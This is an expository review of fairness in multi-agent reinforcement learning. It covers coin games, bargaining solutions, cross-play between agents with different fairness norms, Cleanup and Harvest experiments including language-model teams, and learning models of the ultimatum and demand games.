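Demir and colleagues propose comparing how well each agent does within its own range of possible outcomes. They illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, one gets 1 year and the other 6. But the first prisoner's possible sentences run from 0 to 3 years and the second's from 5 to 8, so each is two-thirds of the way from its worst outcome to its best. The general formula is:

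Standing = (reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

A standing of 0 is the agent's worst outcome and 1 is its best. Inequity aversion and social value orientation work as before, but compare standings instead of raw rewards.

Demir and colleagues also multiplied each agent's social penalty by its own weight, so that an agent with more influence over the game has a stronger reason to behave well. They no longer gave agents constant access to everyone's rewards. An agent learns another's standing when that agent is in view. For agents out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see. With only two players, no third agent can pass on information, so a player would have to rely on an old estimate until its partner came back into view.

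### Two experiments with unequal players

Demir and colleagues tested the revised methods in their two unequal versions of Coins, first the one with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 points per coin, and then the one in which one agent's thefts make only coins of its own colour appear for a while.

The agents learned by deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each possible action. Demir and colleagues compared five kinds of training: the agents' own rewards alone, the two original fairness methods and the two revised ones. They ran ten trials of each, with episodes of 500 steps.

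With unequal rewards, ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, unlike selfish training, but it worked poorly, especially for the agent with the higher rewards. With the revised version, both agents learned to take only their own coins. Social value orientation helped only slightly in its original form and more in its revised form. The ranking was similar in the second experiment, where revised inequity aversion reached full cooperation much faster than the original, and revised social value orientation was more cooperative than the original.

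These results show that the revised methods encourage own-colour play. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from comparing standings, because the agents' weights changed as well. The researchers set those weights by hand:

| Agent | Weight with inequity aversion | Weight with social value orientation |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: 1.5 points per coin | 12 | 6 |
| First experiment: 0.5 points per coin | 4 | 2 |
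| Second experiment: ordinary agent | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Second experiment: agent whose thefts change the coins | 8 | 1.5 |

The original methods have no such weights, which is the same as setting them all to 1. Part of the increase only makes up for using standings, which are smaller numbers because they lie between 0 and 1. For example, if an agent's recent reward ranged from −2 to 1, using standings would divide every gap by 3, but a weight of 13.5 would still make the penalty 4.5 times as strong as before (own calculation). The local feedback probably made no difference in these two experiments, because each agent could see the whole grid.

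The second experiment gives another reason to suspect the weights. Its two agents earn equal amounts when both cooperate, so raw equality doesn't penalize them for cooperating, yet the revised methods still did better. Comparing standings may have helped earlier in training, when the agents were stealing and their scores differed, but stronger penalties could also explain the result. Training the original methods with the same increase in penalty strength would help settle this.

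### Does own-colour play pass the test at fifteen to one?

In Demir and colleagues' game with unequal rewards, own-colour play puts both agents three-quarters of the way up their respective point ranges (own calculation). The agent with the larger rewards gets 120 points in a range from −60 to 180, and its partner gets 40 in a range from −20 to 60.

The Unfair Coin game doesn't work out this way, because the odds do more than change the scale of the payoffs. For each player, the lowest of the four basic payoffs comes from being exploited and the highest from exploiting the other. Green's run from −75 to 155 and red's from −5 to 85. Own-colour play gives them 150 and 10 points:

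Green's standing = (150 + 75) / 230 = 0.98

Red's standing = (10 + 5) / 90 = 0.17

So even by a measure designed to protect unequal cooperators, own-colour play strongly favours green. Indiscriminate play favours red just as strongly, with green at 0.02 and red at 0.83.

Equal standing is possible on the efficient line, where red takes some green coins and green takes no red ones. If red takes about 34 green coins, green finishes on 49 points and red on 44, and both have a standing of 0.54. That is almost the same as the equal split, but only by coincidence, because it depends on the assumption that an unopposed thief gets half of the other's coins. If a thief could get only 38 per cent, as selfish agents did in the ordinary SocialJax game, equal standing would mean about 73 points for green and 36 for red. If a thief could get all of them, it would mean −52 for green and 77 for red. Equal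 standing is hard to defend as a rule for dividing points when its result depends this much on the players' ability to steal.

The version that Demir and colleagues ran could give yet another answer, but they did not test it at these odds. It uses the highest and lowest recent rewards that each agent has had, rather than theoretical limits. Rewards lose half their weight in about six steps (own calculation from their settings). Suppose each agent's recent reward has ranged from −2, just after a theft, to 1, just after collecting a coin. An agent that has neither gained nor lost anything lately has a recent reward of 0 and a standing of 0.67. Under own-colour play, red would be at 0.67 most of the time, while green would move between 0.67 and 1. The gap would look much smaller than 0.98 against 0.17, because red's standing would hardly reflect how rarely it gets a coin.

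It is also unclear which player should have the larger weight. Demir and colleagues say that agents with inherent advantages should meet a stricter standard, which suggests green. But they also want more restraint from agents with more power to affect the game, which suggests red, because red has fifteen times as many of its partner's coins to steal as green does.

Demir and colleagues' method is better for detecting cooperation than for deciding who should get what. In their first experiment, own-colour play gives one agent three times as many points as the other, and the method counts this as fair because both are equally far up their own ranges. A luck egalitarian would reply that the ranges are a matter of luck. Demir and colleagues' own comparison with taxes supports this objection, since they argue that charging everyone the same amount is unfair to people with low incomes and that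 those who earn more should contribute more. In the Unfair Coin game, that is an argument for green to give something up.

### Bargaining from what happens without a deal

Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, set out four standard ways of choosing an agreement:

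- The Nash solution has the highest product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the players gains in proportion to the largest gain each could have had.
- The egalitarian solution makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible.
- The utilitarian solution has the highest total and ignores the disagreement point.

Stastny and colleagues use selfish play, in which both players collect every coin they can, as the disagreement point for the ordinary Coin Game. Each player's expected payoff from selfish play is zero in that game. In the Unfair Coin game, selfish play gives green −70 and red 70.

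To find the Nash solution, let *g* be green's score and *r* be red's. On the efficient line, green loses 3 points for each point that red gains, so *g* = 180 − 3*r*. The product of the gains is then:

(*g* + 70)(*r* − 70) = (250 − 3*r*)(*r* − 70)

This is zero when *r* is 70 or 83.3 and highest halfway between them, at 76.7, where green has −50 points. The returns per coin are −0.3125 for green and 0.479 for red. Red takes about 67 of the 150 green coins, only 8 fewer than it would without an agreement.

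The other solutions that use the disagreement point give similar results. If neither player may end up worse off than under selfish play, green can gain at most 40 points and red at most 13.3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player half of its maximum gain, the same outcome as the Nash solution. The egalitarian solution gives each player a gain of 10, so green finishes on −60 and red on 80.

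Compared with selfish play, the equal split costs red 25 points and gains green 115, so a red player that cared only about its own score would refuse the deal. Green is usually seen as the one making the sacrifice because it gives up 105 points compared with own-colour play.

### Should a harmful fallback count?

The result depends mostly on the choice of disagreement point. The same Nash formula gives three very different answers:

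| What happens without an agreement | Scores without an agreement (green, red) | Nash solution (green, red) |
|---|---|---|
| Both players take any coin | −70, 70 | −50, 77 |
| Nobody collects anything | 0, 0 | 90, 30 |
| Each player takes only its own colour | 150, 10 | 150, 10 |

The last row is a special case because own-colour play is already efficient. No other outcome is better for both players, so they have nothing to bargain over. Anyone who thinks a fair negotiation must start from a situation without theft will therefore end up defending own-colour play.

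The practical argument for using selfish play is that an agreement lasts only if both sides prefer it to walking away, because no court or referee in this game can hold red to a worse deal. A proposal that gives red fewer than 70 points may be fair, but a selfish red player has no reason to follow it.

But a prediction about what red would accept doesn't settle what is fair. Almost all of red's fallback comes from taking green coins, and the harm this does to green helps red in the negotiation. In the Nash solution, each point that green's fallback drops lowers green's final score by half a point and raises red's by a sixth. Red would therefore get a better deal if it could hurt green more, even if it gained nothing directly.

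Rawls rejected this kind of bargaining as a model of justice. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) quotes Rawls's view that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to answer Rawls while keeping Nash bargaining. It has the parties choose disagreement points that serve as rights and give them equal bargaining power. In the online essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor suggests "kinder fallback points" that depend less on threats, but presents the problem as unsolved.

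In red's defence, it behaves no worse than green in selfish play, since both take half of all the coins. It comes out ahead only because it has fewer coins to lose. But having fewer coins to lose is also luck, and it comes from the same odds that favour green when the players respect each other's colours. Someone who rejects green's 150 points because green didn't earn the odds can't consistently give red credit for its 70 points.

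A test from Stastny and colleagues helps to narrow the choice. They call an efficient outcome unreasonable if no impartial measure of welfare would rate it best. An impartial measure gives the same rating when the players swap scores. The Nash solution from selfish play gives −50 to green and 77 to red, so an impartial measure based only on the scores must rate it the same as 77 for green and −50 for red. But the players could have reached 77 for green and 34 for red, which is better for red than the swapped outcome and no worse for green. This rules out the Nash solution, and the same argument rules out every other efficient outcome in which red is ahead (own calculation).

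If only the final scores matter and both players count equally, the fair outcome lies somewhere between own-colour play and the equal split, with red taking between 0 and 35 green coins. Red can be justified in taking more than 35 only if something else counts too, such as its power to steal. That power may well determine what selfish agents do, but the case for treating it as a matter of fairness is weak.

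Within that range, reasonable people can still disagree, because respectable principles support different choices. Stastny and colleagues give the example of an unequal game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1 points, and the other gives them 2 each. The first has the higher total, the second is equal, and tossing a coin between them gives the highest product of expected scores.

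### Equality without the waste

In a single game with fixed colours, equality is expensive because green has no efficient way to give red anything. It can only let red take a green coin, which costs green 3 points and gives red 1. If the players could transfer points, they could collect their own colours, earn 160 points together and then have green pay 70 to red. Each would finish on 80 instead of 45. (By Kim and Sycara's standard, which counts only the points that each player collects, this would still be unequal.)

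Transfers would remove the waste, but not the disagreement about where bargaining should start. If selfish play is the disagreement point, cooperation creates 160 points to share. The Nash solution would give each player 80 points more than selfish play, so green would finish on 10 and red on 150, the reverse of their scores under own-colour play.

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) tests a form of transfer in its modified Coin Game. At every step, a third party called the principal offers both players the same contract, under which they keep a share of what they earn and the principal keeps the rest. Players lose a small amount for acting and can reject the contract. For any given set of actions, changing the share moves points between the parties without changing the total, which players in the Unfair Coin game can't do.

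The principal learns which share to offer. In the fairest version, its training reward is its own income minus a penalty for differences in wealth among all three parties. The study compares this version with other kinds of principal, averaging results over five random seeds. In the table, 1 minus the Gini coefficient measures equality, with 1 being the most equal.

| Principal | Total wealth | 1 − Gini | Wealth of the poorest |
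|---|---|---|---|
| None (two players only) | 44.6 | 0.952 | 18.0 |
| Maximizes its own income | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Always lets players keep two-thirds | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Also rewarded for players' earnings | 43.0 | 0.852 | 6.9 |
| Penalized for unequal wealth | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The principal with the inequality penalty achieved the most equal result and tied for the highest total, so transfers in this game made near-equality possible without reducing total wealth. A somewhat smaller or larger penalty gave similar scores.

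The players may not have benefited, however. The principal is one of the three parties, so it takes about a third of the total when wealth is equal. With a total of 45.5 and at least 14.7 for the principal, the poorer player averaged at most about 15.4, less than the 18.0 it had without a principal (own calculation). This comparison is rough because the published figures for the game without a principal don't seem fully consistent. A total of 44.6 with 18.0 for the poorer player would normally put 1 minus the Gini coefficient at about 0.90, not the published 0.952.

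The modified game also leaves out the hardest part of the Unfair Coin game, because nobody loses points when another player takes their coin. The theory behind the contracts assumes that the game's rewards are never negative. A principal in the Unfair Coin game would have to discourage theft as well as redistribute income. An equal split would help discourage theft, because a player that received half of the pair's total would lose half a point with every theft, whoever committed it.

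## Do the results hold with new partners and in larger games?

In the Unfair Coin experiment, Kim and Sycara trained each green player with one red player, and both used the same method. Their argument that all returns become equal also assumes that every agent uses FCGrad. Kim and Sycara report results only for self-play, where agents are tested with the partner they trained with, and not for cross-play, where they are tested with a separately trained partner.

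A rough calculation shows why the partner matters. Suppose a green player takes only green coins, and each red player steals at the rate it learned in its own training. Over 160 coins, if red learned to steal nothing, green would score 150 and red 10. If red learned to take 35 green coins, each would score 45. If red took about 38 per cent of green's coins, the rate at which the selfish agents that Guo and colleagues trained in SocialJax took each other's, green would score −21 and red 67 (own calculation). Green's own habits hardly affect the split, because only 10 of the 160 coins are red. Equal scores in self-play may therefore depend almost entirely on the red player that green happened to train with.

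### Partners with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in 2021. They were thinking, for example, of two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them without agreeing on what counts as a good deal. For their experiments, they built the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, in which two coins appear on the grid at once. The players must step onto the cooperation coin together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the disagreement coin.

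The players earn the highest total if they always take the cooperation coin, but one of them then gains more than the other. To even out the gains, the disadvantaged player must occasionally take the disagreement coin, and its partner must not retaliate. As in the Unfair Coin game, the highest total and the most equal split require different behaviour.

Most of the evidence comes from agents that are based on Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat design but punish more harshly, using a policy that minimizes the partner's reward. Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents to cooperate by maximizing total reward, and others by maximizing total reward minus a penalty for unequal recent rewards. They also tested Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which each agent accounts for how its own policy affects its partner's next update.

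To compare the results, they needed a score that didn't favour either idea of fairness. For each welfare function, they calculated:

Score = (welfare achieved − welfare if cooperation fails) / (best possible welfare − welfare if cooperation fails)

They then kept the higher of the two scores. A pair gets 1 if its outcome is the best possible by either standard, and 0 if it does no better than it would by completely failing to cooperate.

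In the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually managed to cooperate. In the asymmetric game, they did slightly worse than in self-play if both had trained on the same welfare function, and much worse if they hadn't. These are the cross-play scores for the tit-for-tat agents, where "either" means an agent that accepts both welfare functions:

| First player's aim | Second player: total | Second player: equality | Second player: either |
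|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The mismatch does serious damage in only one direction. The score is 0.12 when the first player aims for the highest total and the second aims for equality, but 0.92 when the aims are reversed. This is probably because the players' positions are unequal. A disadvantaged player that aims for equality takes disagreement coins, and an advantaged partner that aims only for the highest total treats this as defection and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues observed their agents making this mistake. With the aims reversed, the advantaged player would tolerate its partner taking disagreement coins, but the partner never does.

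The LOLA results are weaker evidence. In this game, LOLA mostly produced egalitarian policies, and the researchers labelled some of them "utilitarian" based on small differences. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins competently.

The same clash could happen in the Unfair Coin game if green had trained for the highest total and red for an equal split. Red would take 35 green coins, green would treat this as theft and start taking red coins, and red would respond by taking every coin it could, leading to indiscriminate play. Red would have little selfish reason to compromise, because it scores more from indiscriminate play than from an equal split. In Stastny and colleagues' game, both players have a reason to avoid perfect mutual punishment because it leaves them with nothing.

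### The cost of being flexible

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a "norm-adaptive" agent, which can follow more than one norm. It starts with one welfare function from a list. If its partner seems to be following a different function on the list, the agent picks again at random instead of punishing. It punishes only behaviour that none of the listed functions would explain. In the table above, when the first player accepts either aim, its score with an equality-minded partner rises from 0.12 to 0.91.

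But a flexible agent can be exploited. If it accepts both the highest total and equality, and its partner accepts only equality, the pair will end up with equality. Whoever benefits from equality therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, one that accepts nothing else. The other side can reason the same way, and two stubborn agents with different norms are back at 0.12.

Insisting on the norm that favours it benefits an agent only if its partner gives way. If both agents insist, and each norm is an equilibrium, meaning that complying is the best reply to a partner that complies, then neither can earn more than it would have by adopting its partner's norm. A designer who doesn't know what the other agent will do has to weigh any loss from such a clash against the chance that the partner gives way.

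The method also depends on information that real negotiators may lack. The agents know each other's rewards, and their designers list the acceptable norms in advance.

Training with many different partners may produce more general flexibility. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) tests this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that trained against a varied pool of fixed strategies learned to identify their partner's strategy during a game and choose the best reply. Other agents, trained against these adaptable ones, learned to extort them. When two extortionists played each other, their attempts at exploitation pushed both towards cooperation.

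In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that trained with a mixed pool of learners and fixed strategies ended up cooperating, while those that trained with only one other learner ended up defecting against each other. Kim and Sycara's agents also had just one partner each, though most of the methods gave each agent some reward for its partner's success. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, so this experiment doesn't show whether varied partners would help agents that disagree about a fair split.

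### Four agents in Cleanup and Harvest

Kim and Sycara also tested their seven methods in two larger games, Cleanup and Harvest, each with four agents that earn 1 point per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent clears away waste, a task that earns no points and has no equivalent in coin games. In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain nearby, so agents that take too many can permanently empty the orchard. In a coin game, new coins keep appearing however many the players take.

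Kim and Sycara made the games unfair by fixing the starting positions, with two agents near the apples and two farther away. This is probably a milder handicap than having one coin in sixteen, because the farther agents can walk to the apples.

The table gives the Gini coefficient for each method, with its rank in brackets. If no return is negative, the coefficient can't exceed 0.5 for two players or 0.75 for four, so the ranks are easier to compare across games than the values. The coefficient for individual reward exceeds 0.5 in Coins because some returns were negative.

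| Method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCGrad | 0.010 (1) | 0.223 (1) | 0.093 (2) |
| PCGrad | 0.039 (2) | 0.469 (4) | 0.101 (3) |
| Fixed mix | 0.048 (3) | 0.266 (2) | 0.146 (6) |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 (4) | 0.536 (6) | 0.087 (1) |
| AgA | 0.238 (5) | 0.331 (3) | 0.123 (4) |
| Collective reward | 0.474 (6) | 0.558 (7) | 0.182 (7) |
| Individual reward | 0.509 (7) | 0.522 (5) | 0.136 (5) |

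FCGrad stays at or near the top in all three games, and collective reward stays near the bottom. The order of the other methods changes considerably. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation is 0.68 between Coins and Cleanup, 0.54 between Coins and Harvest, and 0.21 between Cleanup and Harvest (own calculation). None reaches the value of about 0.79 needed for statistical significance by the usual standard with only seven methods. The Unfair Coin game is therefore a poor guide to how most of these methods would rank elsewhere.

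Inequity aversion's ranking changes the most, but it did poorly in both of the larger games. Agents trained this way failed to learn Cleanup effectively and earned poor returns in Harvest. Their low Gini in Harvest means that they earned similarly poor returns. FCGrad scores higher than inequity aversion in both games on Kim and Sycara's combined measures, which also count the size of the returns.

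The fixed mix fell from third place in Coins to sixth in Harvest, but its weights also changed. Kim and Sycara raised β, the weight on the collective return, from 0.5 in Coins to 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest. After adjusting for the number of players, another agent's point counted 0.33 times as much as one's own in Coins, 0.37 times in Cleanup and 0.5 times in Harvest (own calculation). The mix used in Harvest was therefore closer to pure collective reward, which gave the least equal results in that game. FCGrad used the same values of β, so its advantage over the fixed mix must come from how it handles conflicts.

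Even FCGrad's agents had far from equal returns in Cleanup. The Gini coefficient was about the same as for a split of 12, 20, 28 and 40 per cent (own calculation), though Kim and Sycara describe the four returns as reasonably similar. Roles were much more extreme under collective reward, where one agent learned to monopolize the apples while another mostly cleaned.

Fairness does not seem to have reduced returns much in these games. FCGrad's average return in Cleanup was comparable to that of agents trained to maximize the average, and in Harvest it was higher. But in the Unfair Coin game, an equal split gives a total at least 44 per cent below the highest possible, however well the agents learn. Cleanup agents can share the work without lowering the total, and agents trained to maximize the average may fail to do so. A good result for FCGrad in Cleanup or Harvest may therefore show that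 it learns a difficult task well, rather than that it balances fairness and total return better.

Having more than two players also changes the comparison in FCGrad, because each agent checks its return against the group average. If four agents have 0, 0, 30 and 70 points, the average is 25. The agent with 30 is above average, so in a conflict FCGrad gives priority to the collective return, even though that agent is 40 points behind the leader.

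### Unequal rewards among ten agents

Demir and colleagues put ten agents in an orchard in their version of Harvest. Five earned 1.5 points per apple and the other five earned 0.5. Agents could zap each other with a beam, which removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Selfish agents collected apples too quickly and fought, and those with low rewards were more aggressive.

Ordinary inequity aversion made the low-reward agents stop moving, leaving the apples to the others. The size of the penalty may explain this. If all ten agents picked apples at the same steady rate, a low-reward agent's penalty for being behind would be about 30 times its reward from apples (own calculation from the published settings). Picking an apple narrows the gap a little, but an agent may struggle to learn that when nearly all of its training signal comes from a penalty it can't remove.

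Under the other standard method, social value orientation with a target of equal rewards, both groups fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were deliberately targeting richer ones to narrow the reward gap.

In the Unfair Coin game, an aversion to being behind pushes red to take green coins. In Harvest, a poor agent can't take points from a richer one, so the same aversion leads it to give up or attack. The effect of a fairness penalty therefore depends heavily on the actions available.

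Demir and colleagues' revised methods, which compare each agent's reward with its own usual range, removed the incentive to target richer agents and increased cooperation. The methods had similar benefits when all apples were worth the same but five agents had a wider beam. In Harvest, unlike in Coins, no agent could see the whole orchard, so the experiments also tested whether agents could manage without constant access to everyone's rewards.

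### Language models that have to discover the rules

A language model can have knowledge of cooperation and fairness before it plays a game. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight recent models could use such knowledge in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In the main experiment, five copies of the same model played together. Each model played three episodes of each game, and each episode had five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map.

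The agents couldn't talk to each other or see each other's scores. They learned by recording what their actions did and keeping written notes, part of which carried over to the next trial. In the Cleanup version, they had to find out which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste, and there were more than 57 million possible sets of rules. In the Harvest version, an apple's value and its effect on regrowth depended on its colour and ripeness.

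Most models did better in Cleanup once they had learned some of the rules, but their cooperation didn't last. Guo, Fang and colleagues used an "effective number of cleaners" to measure how widely the agents shared the cleaning. It is 5 if all five agents do the same amount and 1 if one agent does everything. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model.

A falling number may mean that a team is dividing the work efficiently rather than that some agents are free-riding. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and earning high returns. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. In one trial, a copy of GPT-6-Luna ate 39 apples without cleaning anything, while another copy in the same team cleared 49 cells and ate none. One agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on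 harvesting". These agents were identical and had the same instructions, so a large inequality can develop from roles alone, without odds like the Unfair Coin game's fifteen to one.

In Harvest, every team ran out of apples, but Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard going much longer than the others and had the highest average return, 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Most of its lead over the weakest teams came from eating apples at the right time. It ate 72 per cent of its apples at the most valuable stage, while the other models ate 35 to 52 per cent of theirs then. The number of apples eaten differed less, at about 16 per agent for Claude and about 14 for the others (own calculation). Claude's teams combined high returns with one of the most even distributions of points in both games.

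The researchers then put five different models into one team, which amounts to a cross-play test. In Cleanup, Claude noticed that some of the others had almost stopped cleaning and did a growing share of the work itself. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. The models that cleaned least gained the most, while Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself.

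In Harvest, Claude stopped holding back. "Apples held back mostly go to others", it noted after one trial, and the mixed team emptied the orchard as quickly as the weaker teams had. A single agent can keep a river clean by working harder, but it can't protect apples from four others that keep eating them. Claude's cooperation in self-play therefore didn't predict what would happen with other partners.

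Three episodes per game are too few to rank models that performed similarly. The instructions also told each agent that only its own apples or points counted towards its score, so some of the free-riding may reflect how well the models followed instructions. The experiment gives little evidence of how they would act if someone asked them to be fair.

### Third parties and reputation

In the two-player Coin Game, the victim of a theft always knows who did it, and no bystander can intervene. Adding players makes restraint harder to learn. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested versions with two, four and six agents. About half of the coins that selfish learners collected were of their own colour with two agents, but only 16 per cent were with six. Both shares are roughly what would result if agents ignored colour. If a theft still costs the owner 2 points and all colours are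 equally common, the combined score of agents that ignore colour averages 0 per coin with two players and −0.67 with six (own calculation).

Altmann and colleagues tried to encourage cooperation by letting agents send each other small rewards. Their best method raised the share of own-colour coins to 97 per cent with two agents, in a version with smaller rewards, but only to 50 per cent with six. The range of reward sizes that worked also narrowed as they added agents. A β tuned for two players in the Unfair Coin game might be similarly unreliable in a larger group. DRIVE, a newer incentive method from *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), works well in ordinary coin games with two and four agents, even when the rewards change.

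Larger groups also make reputation possible. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents belong to a social network and play the Coin Game with randomly chosen partners. Each agent judges others by their two previous interactions and shares its assessments with its neighbours, so a player who steals from one partner can suffer for it in a later game with another.

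In the two-player Unfair Coin game, green has no effective way to deter red from stealing. Reputation might provide one if players changed partners and sometimes changed colours. A red player gains 75 points by taking half of a restrained partner's green coins. If later partners learn of the theft and one does the same to it when it is playing green, it loses 225 points. Theft would therefore lose points on average if it led to this punishment more than one time in three (own calculation). Other players would have an incentive to punish, since they would keep the coins, but this would also give every red player a reason to believe that its partner was a thief.

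## What can small bargaining games tell us about fairness among people?

The players in the Unfair Coin experiment were all computer programs, so their scores are at best indirect evidence about people. Researchers know much more about how people divide money in two simpler games, the ultimatum game and the demand game.

### Two ways to divide a sum of money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. But people usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and about half of responders reject offers below 20 per cent, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues,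 2026). A responder who rejects $20 out of $100 gives up $20 to stop the proposer getting $80.

In the demand game, two players simultaneously name the share they want. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Self-interest doesn't single out one division. If one player demands 70 per cent, the other does best by demanding 30, and the same goes for 90 and 10 or 50 and 50. Yet people strongly favour equal splits, and Torsell says in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* that rationality and selfishness alone can't explain this bias.

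A concern for fairness could explain both findings, but in some models, players that care only about their own payoff also end up dividing the money equally.

### Fair offers from learners that only want money

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two programs play the ultimatum game many times, taking turns as proposer. Both used a simple form of Q-learning that keeps its reward estimates in a table. The proposer could offer 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the money, and the responder could set the minimum it would accept at the same three levels. Both players knew the previous offer and minimum. Each program's only reward was its own share of the money.

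The outcome depended on two settings. The learning rate is the weight a player gives the latest round when updating its table, so a low rate means a long memory. The discount factor is how much a reward in the next round is worth compared with the same reward now. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, most pairs settled on equal splits. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.1, low offers and low minimums prevailed. When both settings were 0.9, players forgot earlier rounds too quickly to settle reliably on any one division.

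A patient responder can gain by rejecting low offers. Suppose it always plays the same role and the proposer keeps offering 30 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.9, accepting forever is worth 3 times the sum at stake in one round, while rejecting one offer and getting half from then on is worth 4.5 times that sum. The responder still gains if it has to reject four offers in a row, but not five. At a discount factor of 0.1, even one rejection loses the responder more than it can gain (own calculation). There is also less to gain by refusing when the low offer is close to half. Nearly all players settled on equal splits when the low offer was 10 per cent, but only about half did when it was 45 per cent.

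These programs show that fair offers don't require a preference for fairness, but they explain only part of what people do. People also reject low offers in one-off games with strangers, where refusing can't lead to a better offer later. Perhaps they carry over habits from repeated dealings, but that is a further assumption. The game's limited options also help to produce equal splits. A responder that wants more than 30 per cent can only ask for 50 or 80, so the model can't show whether learners would have settled for 40.

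### When the same learners stop being fair

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, used the same offers, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, but gave each player a fixed role. When the players were rewarded only with money, they chose the equal split about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a fairness reward, which both players received whenever their payoffs were equal. As the researchers gave this reward more weight, the share of equal offers rose to nearly 100 per cent.

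The responders reacted less predictably. When fairness had a moderate weight, most lowered their minimum to 30 per cent, although proposers were offering 50. They lost nothing by doing so, and the lower minimum saved the deal when a proposer occasionally made a low offer at random. When only fairness counted, responders chose the three minimums about equally often, including 80 per cent, which ruins the deal, because they earned the same fairness reward whether both players got nothing or each got half.

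Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the proposer based its choice only on its own previous offer, not on the responder's minimum, and had no fairness reward. When the responder had no fairness reward either, fair offers disappeared, even though both players were as patient as before. Fair offers returned when the responder's fairness reward was large enough. Neither version quite matches what people know, because a human proposer usually learns whether the responder accepted but not the lowest offer they would have taken.

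Looking further ahead can even reduce fairness. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, studied populations in which successful strategies spread. Proposers offered either 50 or 5 per cent, and responders simultaneously demanded one or the other. A player could always choose high, always choose low, copy its partner's last move or do the opposite of that move. Each round had a fixed chance of being followed by another.

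If both players copy, they start with an equal split and keep it. But a proposer that always offers 5 per cent can exploit a copying responder. The proposer gets nothing in the first round, when the responder demands half. After that, the responder copies the low offer and the proposer keeps 95 per cent. On average, the proposer earns more this way than from equal splits if the chance of another round is above 0.5/0.95, or about 53 per cent (an average game of just over two rounds). Above that level, the only fair pair that could resist invasion by players who always chose low was a copying proposer with a responder that always demanded half. Even this pair could not resist every kind of unfair newcomer. In simulated populations of 50 proposers and 50 responders, fairness was lower when the chance of another round was 90 per cent than when it was 30 per cent.

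The responders in the 2024 model became fairer with patience because they could learn to hold out. Mandal and colleagues' copiers give in after one round, so a longer game benefits whoever exploits them. The researchers point to an experiment in which people played the ultimatum game repeatedly with the same partner. Tough responders, who rejected many fair offers to build a reputation, caused the fair behaviour. This supports the idea that holding out leads to fair offers in repeated games, though these responders wanted a large share rather than an equal one.

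### Why equal division evolves so often

The philosopher Brian Skyrms made a well-known evolutionary argument about fairness in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), using the demand game to model a large population. Each individual always makes the same demand, individuals meet at random, and demands that earn more than average become more common. Torsell reports that Skyrms ran simulations from many starting mixtures and found that the most common stable outcome was everyone demanding half.

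The other stable states are unequal and wasteful. Suppose players divide 10 units and can each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. A population can get stuck with one-third of its members demanding 2.5 and two-thirds demanding 7.5. Modest players always get their 2.5. Greedy players get 7.5 when they meet a modest player and nothing otherwise, which also averages 2.5. Half of the resource is wasted. Yet a newcomer who demands 5 succeeds only against modest players and averages 1.67, so the fair demand can't spread (own calculation).

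Skyrms argued that fair players have a better chance if similar individuals tend to meet. In this example, two fair players get 5 each, while two greedy players get nothing. A fair newcomer does better than the others if more than one meeting in six is reserved for players of the same type and the rest are random (own calculation).

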